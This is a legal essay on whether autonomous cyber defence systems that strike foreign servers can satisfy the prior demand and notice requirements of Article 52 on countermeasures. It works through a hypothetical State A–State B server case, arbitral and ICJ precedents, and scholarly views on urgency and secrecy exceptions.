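# Whether autonomous cyber responses can satisfy notice requirements before acting

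## Automatic cyber responses and the notices the law asks for

In international law, a countermeasure is an act that would normally breach a State's duty to another State, but is excused because it responds to the other State's breach and aims to end or repair it. The State responding is called the injured State, and the one that committed the original breach is called the responsible State. Before taking a countermeasure, the injured State generally must call on the responsible State to stop and must announce its own decision to act. Lawyers developed these steps from disputes over air routes and river dams that lasted months or years.

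Cyber operations can cause damage within minutes, and some defensive software reacts in less than a second. An automatic response is a cyber operation that a system starts against a hostile operation without a human decision at that moment. In a notified response, people decide to act and notify the responsible State before the operation begins. When an automatic response reaches a server in another country, there may be no time for a human decision or advance notice, and lawyers disagree about whether the response can still be lawful.

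### From detection to action

Most cyber defence starts with monitoring, which the computer scientist Tanel Tammet describes in a chapter of *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), edited by Liivoja and Väljataga. An intrusion detection system compares network traffic with a large set of rules that experts write and update, and it produces an alert when it finds a match. Other tools collect logs from running software and look for unusual patterns. A single detection system may produce millions of alerts a day, nearly all of them noise, so filters remove the familiar ones and an analyst looks at the few that remain.

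A response is automated when an alert triggers an action instead of going to an analyst. Tammet points out that a false alarm sent to an analyst wastes the analyst's time, while one that triggers an automatic block can cut off an innocent outside system. An error does even more harm if the action disables somebody else's machine.

The instructions behind automatic responses vary widely. Tim McFarland, in another chapter of the volume edited by Liivoja and Väljataga, begins with the simplest form: if X happens, do A, otherwise do B. Many firewalls work this way. An intrusion prevention system can also assess whether activity is malicious, reconfigure the firewall to block it and repair some of the damage. Self-adaptive software checks its own performance and changes its low-level steps when they are not working. Learning software generalises from examples, and some keeps learning in use, so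 its operator may not know precisely which rules it is following on a given day.

McFarland mainly argues that all of this software is under human control, which people exercise earlier, when they write the code, set its goal and switch it on. This is a useful correction to talk of machines "choosing", but it resolves less than it seems to. A person who decided months earlier how a system should respond to a certain kind of attack did make a decision, but without any particular attack, server or State in view.

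By 2026 the discussion had moved on to AI agents. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes a loop of four steps: the system monitors signals, evaluates anomalies, acts by isolating, rerouting, blocking or deceiving, and then adjusts its later assessments based on the outcome. Under the paper's definition, an agent chooses among several permitted responses according to context, which excludes older automation that runs a fixed playbook or waits for an operator to confirm, however fast it is. With both fixed playbooks and agents, humans approve the limits beforehand and nobody authorises the individual act. This matters more for the law on notice than the sophistication of the software, because no official is considering the case when the other State would have to be notified.

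### Inside and outside the defender's own network

Legally, where a cyber response takes place matters more than how sophisticated the system is. Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* distinguishes passive defence, which operates only within the system it protects, from active defence, which reaches outside it. Firewalls and antivirus software are passive. The standard example of active defence is the hack-back, which means entering or disabling the systems from which a hostile operation comes.

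A State that blocks traffic at its own border router, or cuts an infected machine off from the rest of its network, ordinarily breaches no duty to anyone, so it needs no legal excuse and the rules on notice do not apply. The same is true of retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaches no legal duty. On the usual view, a hack-back does need an excuse, because entering a server on another State's territory and disabling it violates that State's sovereignty. However, *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2024), a report by a joint group of Chinese and European lawyers, notes that the United Kingdom does not recognise cyber sovereignty as an applicable international rule. On the British view, some intrusions would need no excuse, and so no notice.

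The boundary is also less clear than the two labels suggest. In Yazdinejad and colleagues' power-grid scenario, a system isolates parts of a substation's network and blocks suspicious outside addresses within milliseconds. These steps all happen on the defender's side, but blocking and rerouting may disrupt operators in another country before anyone has told them. That inconvenience, though possibly serious, is still less drastic than switching off a foreign server.

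The automated defences now in service mostly work inside the operator's own network. Yazdinejad and colleagues reported in July 2026 that operators already use AI-assisted intrusion detection, detectors that adapt to changing traffic, and platforms that carry out pre-written responses. They described fully agentic defence as "largely conceptual or early stage" and said that critical infrastructure operators kept their systems under tight safety rules and human oversight. These findings describe what operators permit, not what the software could do if they permitted more.

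Stroppa lists research and development on autonomous cyber defence in Australia, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 2016 NATO set up a research group on software agents that would covertly monitor a network, then destroy or degrade enemy malware. Stroppa also cites a 2012 press report that Japan had asked Fujitsu to build a "search-and-destroy" cyber-weapon. These are programmes and plans, and the list includes no system that a State admits to using against foreign servers without a human decision.

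The nearest public demonstration of an automatic hack-back is Mayhem, a system built by the company ForAllSecure, which won a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Stroppa describes it as designed to stop intrusions as they happened, identify where they came from and exploit weaknesses in the attacker's network to harm the source. Mayhem was a prototype for a simplified operating system, but it combined detection, identification and counter-attack in one machine a decade ago, so automatic hack-back is a realistic subject for legal debate.

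### A server in State B

The example throughout is a hypothetical case. A defence system in State A detects destructive malware, run from a server in State B, on the network it protects. The system predicts damage in six minutes and can disable the server in twenty seconds.

In version one, A and B have no earlier dispute on the matter. In version two, A publicly condemned the same campaign three weeks before. Both versions assume for now that B is responsible, which leaves the question of whether A has the right culprit for later. Both also assume that disabling the server would breach a duty A owes to B, because otherwise A would need no excuse.

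A system that waits until the last moment at which it can still prevent the damage has five minutes and forty seconds before it must act. That is enough time for software to send any number of messages, but it is much less clear whether anyone in B's government could read one, find the server and do something about it.

### What a countermeasure has to satisfy

Costa Rica faced a real case in 2022, when ransomware attacks paralysed its tax and customs systems and kept health workers from patients' records. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, argues that if a State had been legally responsible, Costa Rica could have disabled the computers or servers that launched the ransomware. It could also have acted outside cyberspace, for example by freezing the responsible State's assets or suspending payments owed to it. A countermeasure need not resemble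 the wrong it answers, so a State with slower means available does not have to respond with a cyber operation.

The conditions come largely from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Although the Articles are not a treaty, many of them reflect customary law, the unwritten international law formed by what States generally do and accept as legally required. The Commission's chapter *Countermeasures* sets out each article with an official commentary.

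A countermeasure requires a wrongful act that already exists. Chen and colleagues are firm that an expected breach is not enough, even if it is imminent. In the server example, A could not yet take countermeasures if its only complaint were the damage due in six minutes. Its case has to rest on the intrusion already under way, so the assumption that B is responsible includes the assumption that this intrusion is itself a breach. That is defensible, since both halves of the group accept that a wrongful act need not cause physical damage. But the Chinese members warn that States disagree about what counts as wrongful in cyberspace, and that acting before any actual damage invites conflict.

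A countermeasure must also target the State responsible for the wrongful act. Attribution means establishing that an operation is legally the act of a particular State. A server's location does not establish this, because attackers routinely work through hijacked machines in countries they have no connection to. Chen and colleagues hold that the injured State can act against such a country only if that country itself committed a wrong, for instance by knowingly letting others use its territory for the attack.

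The Commission's commentary in *Countermeasures* warns that a State acting on its own assessment does so "at its own risk", so it is responsible if that assessment is wrong. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but unofficial restatement of the law on cyber operations, agreed, though some would have excused an honest and reasonable error. In the collection edited by Liivoja and Väljataga, Michael Schmitt, who directed that project, sides with the majority. He argues that the less control a State keeps over an operation, the more sensible it is to make that State bear the risk, a reason that applies to automatic systems in particular. It is hard to see why B should bear the loss from an error in A's software.

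A countermeasure must aim to bring the responsible State back to its duties, which are to stop the wrong if it is continuing and to repair its effects. It may not aim to punish. Under Article 49, the injured State acts "to induce" the other State to comply, but disabling a server stops the attack without inducing the other State to do anything. This small problem is mostly not discussed in the cyber literature. Dias and Schmitt both still treat such an operation as a possible countermeasure, and the server example follows them.

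Proportionality, under Article 51, requires the response to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake. Tribunals apply this loosely. In the 1978 Air Service Agreement arbitration between the United States and France, the tribunal accepted American measures that were economically harsher than the French measures that provoked them. In 1997, however, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, found that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube was a disproportionate countermeasure because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river. Dias argues for more precaution in cyberspace because effects spread to unintended systems. A's system may detect malware on the server without detecting what else the server runs.

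Finally, the injured State must, "as far as possible", choose measures that let it resume its own duties afterwards. Dias reads this as a duty to choose a reversible measure where an effective one exists, but not to find the most reversible one. Suspending the server's connection would fit this rule better than wiping its disks. Some measures, including the use of force and breaches of fundamental human rights, remain forbidden however grave the original wrong.

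### Article 52, clause by clause

While those conditions all concern what the injured State does, Article 52 concerns what it must tell the other State beforehand, and this requirement makes the speed of automatic responses a legal problem.

Paragraph 1(a) requires a prior demand, for which older texts use the French word *sommation*. Before taking countermeasures, the injured State must "call upon the responsible State" to fulfil its obligations, that is, to stop the breach and repair it. The commentary in *Countermeasures* explains that countermeasures are exceptional and can have serious consequences, so the other State should first have notice of the claim and "some opportunity to present a response". It adds that States have usually negotiated at length before anyone considers countermeasures, and that an injured State which has already notified its claim in this way does not have to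 do so again. In version two of the example, A may not need to make a new demand, because it has already complained about the campaign. But it is open to argument whether a public condemnation amounts to a call on B to stop, and whether it covers an intrusion that had not yet happened.

Paragraph 1(b) sets out the notice of decision, which requires the injured State to tell the responsible State about "any decision to take countermeasures" and to offer negotiations. This gives the responsible State a chance to reconsider, knowing that countermeasures are coming. According to Chen and colleagues, the injured State does not have to specify which measure it plans to take. A could therefore announce countermeasures without revealing that it has access to the server.

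No clause fixes a waiting period. The commentary in *Countermeasures* allows the demand and the notice to go out close together "or even at the same time", so one message could carry both. It is less clear how soon action may follow. In a draft from July of the same year, the International Law Commission (2001) had added that the time between notice and countermeasures "may be short", but the final commentary omits those words. The Commission may have cut them because they were obvious or because it wanted to withdraw a concession, and it would be unwise to rely much on either reading. The final commentary still keeps the idea of an opportunity to respond, which a demand arriving one second before the server goes down does not provide.

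Paragraph 2 makes an exception to paragraph 1 (b) by letting the injured State take "such urgent countermeasures as are necessary to preserve its rights". The commentary gives the example of a responsible State that might withdraw its assets from the injured State's banks as soon as it learned of a coming freeze, in which case the notice would defeat its own purpose. How far this reasoning applies to malware is disputed.

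The opening words refer only to paragraph 1(b), not paragraph 1(a). On the text, then, urgency excuses the injured State from announcing its decision and offering to negotiate, but not from demanding that the wrong stop. The commentary in *Countermeasures* supports this reading, since it lists the demand and then the notice before introducing the exception with "Notwithstanding this second requirement". Chen and colleagues state that the exception does not cover the demand. Stroppa concludes that an autonomous system might not be entitled to strike back immediately, even in an emergency, unless the injured State has first made its demand. Austria's published position, which NATO CCDCOE reproduces in its online guide to cyber law, also lists a call to cease and a notification, and suggests that the notification may not be required in urgent cases.

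Schmitt's chapter for Liivoja and Väljataga quotes both duties but then discusses them together as a "notice requirement". He observes that an absolute requirement would bar a system from automatically responding to an incoming operation, though it would still allow the use of autonomous tools once notice had been given. He then relies on the provision for urgent countermeasures, and on statements by several States, to suggest that a State could act without notice if it can argue cogently that it had to. This may be right as a reading of State opinion, but it goes beyond the text of Article 52, because the provision for urgent countermeasures does not mention the demand.

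In version one, then, A may well be able to skip the notice of decision. But it has never called on B to stop, and paragraph 2 does not let it skip that step, even with a six-minute deadline.

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has pointed out that the Articles do not bind States as such. It accepted that the proportionality rule in Article 51 reflects custom, but gave Article 52 no comparable endorsement. The commentary in *Countermeasures* states only that the prior demand "appears to reflect a general practice", with support from an arbitral tribunal and the International Court of Justice, and makes no similar statement about the notice of decision. A State that wants to avoid either duty will therefore argue that custom does not require it, and it has a stronger case against the notice than against the demand.

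Paragraphs 3 and 4 matter less in the first few minutes. They require the injured State to suspend its countermeasures once the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides, unless the responsible State fails to take part in good faith. An automatic system that keeps a foreign server disabled for weeks would need someone to check whether these conditions have been met.

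### Who receives a notice

The word "notice" can be confusing because at least three groups might reasonably expect to hear about an operation like A's, for different reasons.

Article 52 concerns only the responsible State. Its purpose is to give B the chance to stop, explain itself or say that A has identified the wrong country. A message that never reaches B's government does not serve that purpose, however many other people receive it.

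A's own ministers, legislators and regulators also want to know who authorised the operation and whether the system stayed within its limits. National law gives them the right to be told. Yazdinejad and colleagues observe that when a response is automated, regulators may ask after an incident who isolated a network segment and find that no human acted at that moment. Responsibility is then spread across designers, operators, vendors and owners. A's duty to report to its overseers is separate from its duty under Article 52 to make a demand to B, and fulfilling one does not fulfil the other.

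As Dias notes, private companies own or run most of the cables, servers and systems that cyber operations pass through, and a countermeasure meant to put pressure on a State may also affect their equipment. So long as the injured State respects the absolute prohibitions, it is not responsible under the law of countermeasures for incidental effects on such third parties. Article 52 gives them no right to a warning either. A may still have practical reasons to contact the company that hosts the server in B, which could perhaps shut it down sooner than a foreign ministry could answer a diplomatic note. If the company is private, though, contacting it does not count as calling upon State B.

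## The view that a demand must always come first

On the strictest reading of the law, State A may not disable the server until it has called on State B to stop, however little time remains. Lawyers who take this view rely on three decisions and on a long record of what States did before they retaliated. The decisions get most of the attention, but they settle less than the passages usually quoted from them suggest.

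### What the tribunals decided

In October 1914 Portuguese soldiers killed three Germans at Naulilaa, a frontier post in southern Angola. German troops from the neighbouring colony then attacked several Portuguese posts in reprisal, although Portugal was neutral at the time. In 1928 an arbitral tribunal held that Germany had acted unlawfully. It said that reprisals, as measures of this kind were then called, were unlawful unless an "unfruitful sommation" (an unmet demand) had come first, as Dias quotes the award. In his 1992 survey of State practice for the International Law Commission, which appears in the United Nations' *Responsabilité des États*, the Italian jurist Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz notes that Germany denied having skipped this step but did not contest the rule. This is some evidence for the rule, since Germany had every reason to contest it. But the tribunal also found that Portugal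 had committed no prior wrong and that the German response was out of all proportion, so the missing demand was only one of its reasons.

Fifty years later, France cited Naulilaa against the United States in the Air Services arbitration. France had stopped Pan Am from moving passengers to a smaller plane in London for the flight on to Paris, and the United States had ordered limits on French flights to Los Angeles. The United States argued that the rule in Naulilaa applied only to armed reprisals, and that it had complied anyway by asking France, without success, to end the breach and agree to arbitration.

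Stroppa lists the tribunal's 1978 award, which upheld the right to take countermeasures, among the authorities for requiring a prior demand. The award is fairly weak support, because if the United States had already made its demand, the tribunal did not need to decide whether it could have taken countermeasures without one.

The clearest statement of this view comes from the International Court of Justice in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). Hungary had abandoned its share of a joint dam project, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the Danube. In paragraph 84 the Court held that the injured State "must have called upon the state committing the wrongful act" to stop or to make reparation. It made no exception for urgency. Czechoslovakia met this condition because it had repeatedly asked Hungary to resume work, but it lost because the Court found the diversion disproportionate.

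No tribunal in these cases rejected an otherwise lawful countermeasure only because nobody had made a demand. The tribunals stated the rule in general terms, and it is fair to rely on that, but they never had to apply it to an emergency measured in minutes, when a State had no time to make a demand.

### What States did before they retaliated

Arangio-Ruiz, the special rapporteur who prepared the Commission's work on State responsibility, described in a 1991 report to the United Nations how scholars disagreed about whether a demand must come first. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen treated reprisals as the normal sanction for a breach and reparation as a possible secondary consequence. On that theory, a State could retaliate without asking for anything. Most writers saw reprisals as a way to get the other State to stop or make amends, so it was natural to require the injured State to ask first.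 Even Paul Guggenheim, who otherwise followed Kelsen, thought a demand was necessary.

Other writers accepted the duty but proposed exceptions, for example for deliberate breaches, continuing breaches or purely economic measures. A hostile intrusion into a foreign network is usually deliberate and often continuing, so the first two exceptions would cover most cases in which anyone wants an automatic response. Arangio-Ruiz did not decide in 1991 whether to accept these exceptions. He thought State practice would be a more reliable guide than the literature, and he reviewed that practice the next year.

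Much of the older practice is gunboat diplomacy. In 1901 France seized the Ottoman customs house at Mytilene, but only after repeated demands and an explicit warning. In 1855 the United States withheld money it owed China after China had acknowledged a violation against an American citizen but refused to pay for it. Arangio-Ruiz cites such episodes because even governments willing to use force thought they had to make a demand first. He does not defend the use of warships to collect debts.

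He acknowledges that it is less clear whether these nineteenth-century governments thought the law obliged them to make a demand, a belief that a customary rule requires. He still thinks the duty was binding by the Second World War, and that the UN Charter's rules against force and in favour of peaceful settlement could only strengthen it.

The post-war record supports him reasonably well. When India banned Pakistani aircraft from its airspace, Pakistan complained that the ban had taken effect at the same time as India's claim for compensation. India replied that it had acted because Pakistan gave no satisfactory answer. Neither government treated the claim as optional. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the United States took care to tell the International Court that its chargé d'affaires had protested at once, and that it had approached Iran several days before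 taking any measures.

The survey also found States that retaliated without first making a demand, and some of these cases are hard to reconcile with the strict view. At Nanjing in 1927, American warships opened fire immediately on soldiers and a crowd who were attacking a group of Americans. When China complained, the United States replied that its ships had had no choice. Arangio-Ruiz accepts that the urgent need to respond to a grave and continuing wrong seemed to justify acting without a demand.

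He argues that practice then changed. In 1975, when Cambodian forces were holding the crew of the American ship Mayaguez, the United States sent a 24-hour ultimatum through the Chinese embassy in Washington and waited for it to expire before using force. From this and a few similar cases, he concludes that States consider a demand necessary even when a flagrant wrong is continuing and calls for urgent action. A handful of rescues is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and the 24 hours allowed in the Mayaguez case is much longer than six minutes.

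Asset freezes are the other group of apparent exceptions. After the Second World War the United States froze the bank deposits of Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania, apparently without a prior demand. Arangio-Ruiz suggests that measures like these came during open disputes in which the governments had already exchanged accusations and arguments, so another demand would have been unnecessary. The freeze of Iraqi assets in August 1990 fits this explanation less well, because it came immediately after the invasion of Kuwait. It fits better if the Security Council's condemnation, adopted at the same time, counts as a demand.

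The explanation excuses a State only from repeating a complaint that its opponent has already heard. Willem Riphagen, the previous rapporteur, would have gone further and allowed protective measures such as freezes without any prior notification where a State's interests needed urgent protection. Arangio-Ruiz rejected that exemption because he thought the wrongdoer should have a chance to comply voluntarily before countermeasures began.

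### What a demand is for

James Crawford, the rapporteur who saw the Articles through to completion, derived the demand from the purpose of countermeasures. According to Dias, Crawford reasoned that a countermeasure must be necessary to bring the responsible State back to its duties, and it may not be necessary if that State would have complied when asked. Sometimes the responsible State does not know it is in breach. In the server example, B could be legally responsible for an operation run by one of its agencies without its foreign ministry knowing about it.

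A demand gives B the information and the chance to act on it. If B shuts the operation down, A no longer needs a countermeasure to stop it, and if B refuses, A knows that the demand was not enough to stop it.

A demand may also help relations between the two governments. Arangio-Ruiz notes in the United Nations survey that the responsible State may admit the act and meet the claim, in which case no dispute arises. A direct exchange before the quarrel becomes public may keep it from escalating quickly. Przemysław Roguski, in his 2022 paper for the Oxford Process, a series of expert discussions on international law in cyberspace, adds that the demand protects against premature and unlawful countermeasures.

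One can also infer from these purposes that a demand benefits a wrongly accused State by letting it answer before the accuser acts against it. Arangio-Ruiz comes close to saying this when he writes that it would be improper to deny the alleged wrongdoer a chance to reply to the allegation. This matters especially in cyberspace, where attackers work through other people's machines. If the accuser has blamed the wrong country, the accused State's reply may be the accuser's last chance to find out before it commits a breach of its own.

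### The rule applied to a machine

Stroppa describes the duty to make a demand as almost unanimously recognised, and notes that the Commission kept it in its later articles on the responsibility of international organisations. She therefore doubts that a system may strike back without an earlier demand, even in an emergency. Her caution is sensible because the decisions she relies on all concern responses that governments had time to consider.

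Her argument here does not depend on how good the software is, although she has separate doubts about machine judgement. A's system could identify B with certainty and disable exactly the right server, and A would still have acted unlawfully if it had never called on B to stop. The duty falls on the State, so A could meet it while using a much cruder system if its foreign ministry had made the demand a month earlier.

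In practice, A would have to keep the hack-back function switched off against each State until it had made a demand about the conduct in question. A could do this during a long campaign by a known opponent. But the function would be useless in the first few minutes of an attack by an opponent A had never dealt with before, when its speed matters most.

In the Oxford Process compendium, Roguski considers the claim that cyber operations need a looser rule. He points to the Commission's description of the target of countermeasures as a State that "refuses to cease that act or provide any redress". It seems indispensable to him that such a State first hear the claim against it. This is the best textual argument for the strict view, since a State can hardly refuse to do something nobody has asked it to do.

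Roguski also contrasts the demand with the notice of decision, which came out of hard bargaining. Early drafts would have made the injured State exhaust other ways of settling the dispute before it took countermeasures. The Commission replaced this with a duty to negotiate, which it adopted by only 13 votes to 9, and then reduced that to a duty to offer to negotiate. A State can plausibly say that custom never contained such a duty. Roguski sees no room for the same doubt about the demand after *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*. To the extent that Britain and Israel deny that a demand is required, he thinks they are trying to create an exception for cyberspace, and that two States are too few to have done so. Dias cites the Czech Republic's 2024 position paper for the view that the demand requirement applies as strictly in cyberspace as anywhere else.

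Roguski concedes that there may be significant policy reasons for dispensing with a demand in urgent cases. A State may need to stop an operation well before forensic work has shown who is behind it. But a State that cannot tell where to send a demand also cannot tell which State it may lawfully take countermeasures against.

### Doubts about the rule

The Italian scholar Carlo Focarelli denied in a 1994 book that customary law requires a demand, or any other offer to settle, before countermeasures. Stroppa records this as a dissent from the general view. If Focarelli is right, the strict view loses its basis, since the Articles alone do not bind States. The evidence can be read his way, because governments have practical reasons to complain before they retaliate, and a habit does not become law merely because it is nearly universal. Arangio-Ruiz's own uncertainty about the nineteenth century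 leaves some room for this reading.

However, Focarelli wrote three years before the International Court listed the demand among the conditions for a lawful countermeasure. The Court's statements are about the best evidence of custom, although they do not create it. Anyone who denies the duty to make a demand first now has to explain why the Court was wrong. Kelsen's theory of reprisals does not explain this, since the Articles define countermeasures as a means of inducing compliance.

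A more practical objection is that a demand is pointless when the damage is minutes away. If B knew nothing about the operation, it is very unlikely to stop it in under six minutes. B is more likely to stop it in time if it ordered the attack, because somebody in B can stop it at once and A only has to reach that person. Even so, A would learn little from five minutes of silence, and a demand might alert the attackers that A had found them.

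When Arangio-Ruiz allowed States to skip a demand that would do no good, he was explaining cases in which earlier exchanges had already served the purpose of a demand. Nothing has served that purpose here, and B remains as uninformed as before. His Nanjing example is closer, but it concerned people under attack, and he concluded only that urgency seemed to justify omitting the demand.

Supporters of the strict view have a better reply, which is that A can still protect itself while it waits. It can block traffic at its own border and isolate the infected machines without asking anyone, and in a grave emergency it may be able to plead necessity. The rule only stops A from using a countermeasure against B before B has heard the complaint. If the defences inside A's network fail, though, A has to take the damage and claim reparation afterwards. For a hospital or a power grid that damage could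 be terrible, and anyone defending the strict view should acknowledge this openly. The risk of such damage is a serious argument for changing the rule, but it is weaker as an argument about the present law, because neither the Court nor Arangio-Ruiz's post-war cases provide an exception for demands that are unlikely to work.

### The two versions of the example

In version one, A has never called on B to stop, so on the strict view a system that disables the server twenty seconds after detection takes an unlawful countermeasure. Waiting until the last safe moment does not help if A sends no demand in the meantime. If A sends a demand immediately and then waits five minutes and forty seconds before acting, a demand has come first. But the Naulilaa tribunal required an unfruitful demand, and it is doubtful that a demand has proved unfruitful before anyone in B could reasonably have read it.

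A's position is much better in version two, where it publicly condemned the same campaign three weeks earlier. The automatic response can pass this test if the condemnation named B as responsible and made clear that the campaign had to stop. B would have had three weeks to act or to protest that A had the wrong country, and the new intrusion would continue a dispute that B already knew about. If A condemned the campaign without saying who was behind it, B has had no claim to answer, and A is in the same position as in version one.

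## The view that urgency or secrecy excuses notice

Many lawyers who accept a general duty of notice think that an injured State may sometimes act before giving notice. They offer two independent justifications, which often appear together in writing on cyber operations. The urgency argument is that the State would lose its rights while it waited. It rests on Article 52(2), which allows urgent countermeasures. The secrecy argument is that notice would ruin the countermeasure or expose a hidden capability. That could be true even if the State had a year to prepare, so Article 52(2) does not obviously cover it.

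### From interim protection to urgent countermeasures

The International Law Commission's 1996 draft required an injured State to negotiate before it took countermeasures, but draft article 48 let that State take "interim measures of protection" in the meantime to preserve its rights. According to the Commission's *Summary record of the 2650th meeting* (2000), a member named Goco pointed out that the commentary traced this phrase to the procedures of international courts, which can order a party to leave matters as they are while a case is pending.

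The 2001 text dropped this category. Paragraph 2 refers only to "urgent countermeasures", so an injured State no longer has to show that its measure belongs to a special protective type. This helps anyone defending a hack-back, because a hack-back does not look much like a court's protective order. But the Commission's own examples stayed close to the old idea. In *Countermeasures* it mentions temporary stay orders and the temporary freezing of assets, which preserve the existing situation during a dispute between two governments. Cutting a server's connection for an hour resembles an asset freeze.

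But a State that freezes bank deposits before they leave the country is preserving its ability to take a countermeasure at all, while State A wants to prevent damage to its own network. The commentary covers both situations, because the Commission wrote that the rights in question include the injured State's "rights in the subject matter of the dispute" as well as its right to take countermeasures. This passage is probably the best support in the Commission's work for applying paragraph 2 to malware.

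A still has to explain why notice would be a problem. If a warning led B to switch off the server, the warning would have worked. A warning would do harm only if B moved the malware to another machine or triggered the damage early, which A could realistically fear if B's own agency is running the operation.

The countermeasure must also be "necessary" to preserve A's rights. If A can stop the damage by blocking traffic at its own border, entering a server in B seems unnecessary.

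The Tallinn Manual 2.0 addresses notice under Rule 21. According to Ashley Deeks's *Defend Forward and Cyber Countermeasures* (2020), the Manual's experts kept the general duty to give notice but did not treat it as categorical. In their view, a State need not give notice when it must act immediately or when notice would make the countermeasure meaningless. The first exception follows Article 52(2) of the Articles on State Responsibility. The second goes further, because notice can make a countermeasure meaningless even in a dispute that has lasted for years.

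Deeks, an American legal scholar, thinks the exception could become the norm in cyberspace. She points to the speed of cyber operations, the limited effect of public warnings on Russia and China, and statements by Western governments. But paragraph 2 assumes that a State ordinarily gives notice, so States would be changing the rule if they applied the exception in most cases.

### Schmitt's case for an automatic response

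*Autonomous cyber capabilities and the international law of sovereignty and intervention* (Schmitt, 2020, later his chapter for Liivoja and Väljataga) applies the urgency argument to machines. A State could meet even an absolute duty of notice by notifying State B on Monday and launching an autonomous tool on Tuesday, whatever route the tool then found through B's network. The legal difficulty therefore comes from the automatic trigger, which a State can avoid while still using autonomous software.

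Schmitt argues against an absolute duty to give notice, partly because some governments have opposed notice where it would reveal sensitive capabilities or make a countermeasure less likely to succeed. In his view, a State still needs a cogent argument for acting without notice, and he accepts that some automatic hack-backs could breach what he calls "the purported notice requirement".

His example is a hostile operation against critical infrastructure that the injured State can defeat only by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability in the responsible State's systems. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed. The example is persuasive mainly because "only" rules out firewalls, isolation and every other defence inside the injured State's own network.

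In this example, the shortage of time is the main excuse for the missing notice, and the need to keep the flaw secret is a weaker one. A notice that left out the planned measure would not tell B where to look, and B is unlikely to find and repair an unknown flaw within minutes. B could take the server offline, but that would also stop the attack unless B moved it to another server.

Few attacks will fit the example. If ransomware reaches a tax office and A can contain it by isolating the infected machines, A has no convincing argument for acting against a foreign server without notice. A State relying on Schmitt would have to limit its system to a small class of emergencies.

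An injured State must also attribute the operation before responding, even in urgent cases. Schmitt requires a relatively high degree of certainty that a particular State is behind the operation, and Dias calls prior attribution indispensable even when speed makes a careful assessment difficult. Chen and colleagues point out that notice gives both governments a chance to clarify the facts before one of them blames the wrong country. A State that takes an urgent countermeasure without notice loses that chance when it has had the least time to investigate.

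### Whether urgency also excuses the demand

Paragraph 2 lifts the requirement to give notice of the decision but leaves the prior demand in place. Some governments and scholars would lift both in an emergency, and their argument from purpose is reasonable. Dias reports that they fear a demand could compromise covert capabilities or let the responsible State evade the countermeasure. They have the same fears about notice. If B would prepare for a hack-back after reading "we have decided to take countermeasures", it might well prepare after reading "stop this operation".

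The Commission nevertheless treated the two steps differently, both in paragraph 2 and in its introduction to the chapter in *Countermeasures*. There it wrote that a demand must precede countermeasures and that an offer to negotiate must accompany them. Under that wording, a State can make the offer while the measure is under way but must make the demand before it begins.

Dias also thinks the demand places very little burden on the injured State, because it needs no special form and has no strict timetable. A general condemnation of the wrongful act might be enough, and so might a collective protest such as the UN General Assembly's 2022 resolution condemning Russia's aggression against Ukraine. In an urgent case, the injured State could act immediately after making the demand. At least five governments seem to favour more flexibility about the demand itself, but Dias believes changing the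 rule would take more State practice and more evidence that States regard the practice as lawful.

Her reading makes the demand easy to satisfy, but B loses its chance to respond. B would at least know what A accuses it of, and A would have to identify the State it was accusing before acting. These benefits are smaller than the one the Commission had in mind.

It is awkward to require the demand but excuse the notice when both would arrive within the same few minutes. Still, anyone who argues that emergencies also excuse the demand has to rely on recent State practice, because the text and the commentary support keeping it.

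### Secrecy when there is plenty of time

A hypothetical case in Deeks illustrates the secrecy argument when there is no deadline. Russian military intelligence inserts malware into the voter rolls of twenty North Carolina counties in 2016 and prevents twenty thousand people from voting. The attacks continue through the 2018 elections, and the United States has reason to expect more aggressive ones in 2020. In response, it temporarily disables a server that carries the Russian Foreign Ministry's communications.

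The United States would have had years to notify Russia, but it might still stay silent because Russia, once warned, could prepare for the countermeasure and get around it. Deeks thinks the duties to demand, notify and offer negotiations are particularly ill-suited to the operations answered by Defend Forward, the American strategy of disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source. Many of those operations are intentional and hostile. One can add that a government that ordered an attack hardly needs notice to know about it.

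Deeks argues that the United States and some of its allies have begun to develop a *lex specialis* for cyber countermeasures, a set of special rules that modify the general ones in this field. To preserve the purpose of notice, she proposes that the United States publicly announce which cyber acts it considers unlawful and open to countermeasures, then notify the wrongdoing State shortly after acting. She conceded in 2020 that these approaches had not yet become custom, because there was not enough practice or enough acceptance of it as law, so her argument is stronger as a proposal than as a defence of a countermeasure taken today.

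In *The Use of Force and Cyber Countermeasures*, Corn and Jensen (2018) list prior notice among several limits on countermeasures that place "unrealistic constraints" on States, along with the bans on anticipatory and collective countermeasures and the lack of any countermeasure against non-State groups. The right of self-defence has far fewer constraints, so a government that finds countermeasures too difficult may describe a hostile operation as more serious than it was in order to respond more forcefully. They argue that relaxing the limits would encourage milder responses.

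This argument is a good reason to worry about rules that nobody can follow, but a less convincing reason to drop notice altogether, because even a State acting in self-defence must immediately report its measures to the UN Security Council. Corn and Jensen want to make a restrained option more attractive to governments, but a government that has delegated its response to software does not choose between restrained and forceful options when the attack arrives. If easier rules led to many more automatic hack-backs, there could be more mistaken ones too.

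The drafting history gives the secrecy argument mixed support. Dias records that objections to prior notice during the drafting included the need to respond covertly as well as promptly. The Commission therefore knew about the problem, but the exception it wrote in paragraph 2 refers only to urgent measures, so it is harder to read secrecy into it. Several governments, including those of Germany, Ireland, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, consistently denied that custom contained a strict duty to notify and offer negotiations beforehand. Their position makes it easier to deny that paragraph 1(b) binds States at all.

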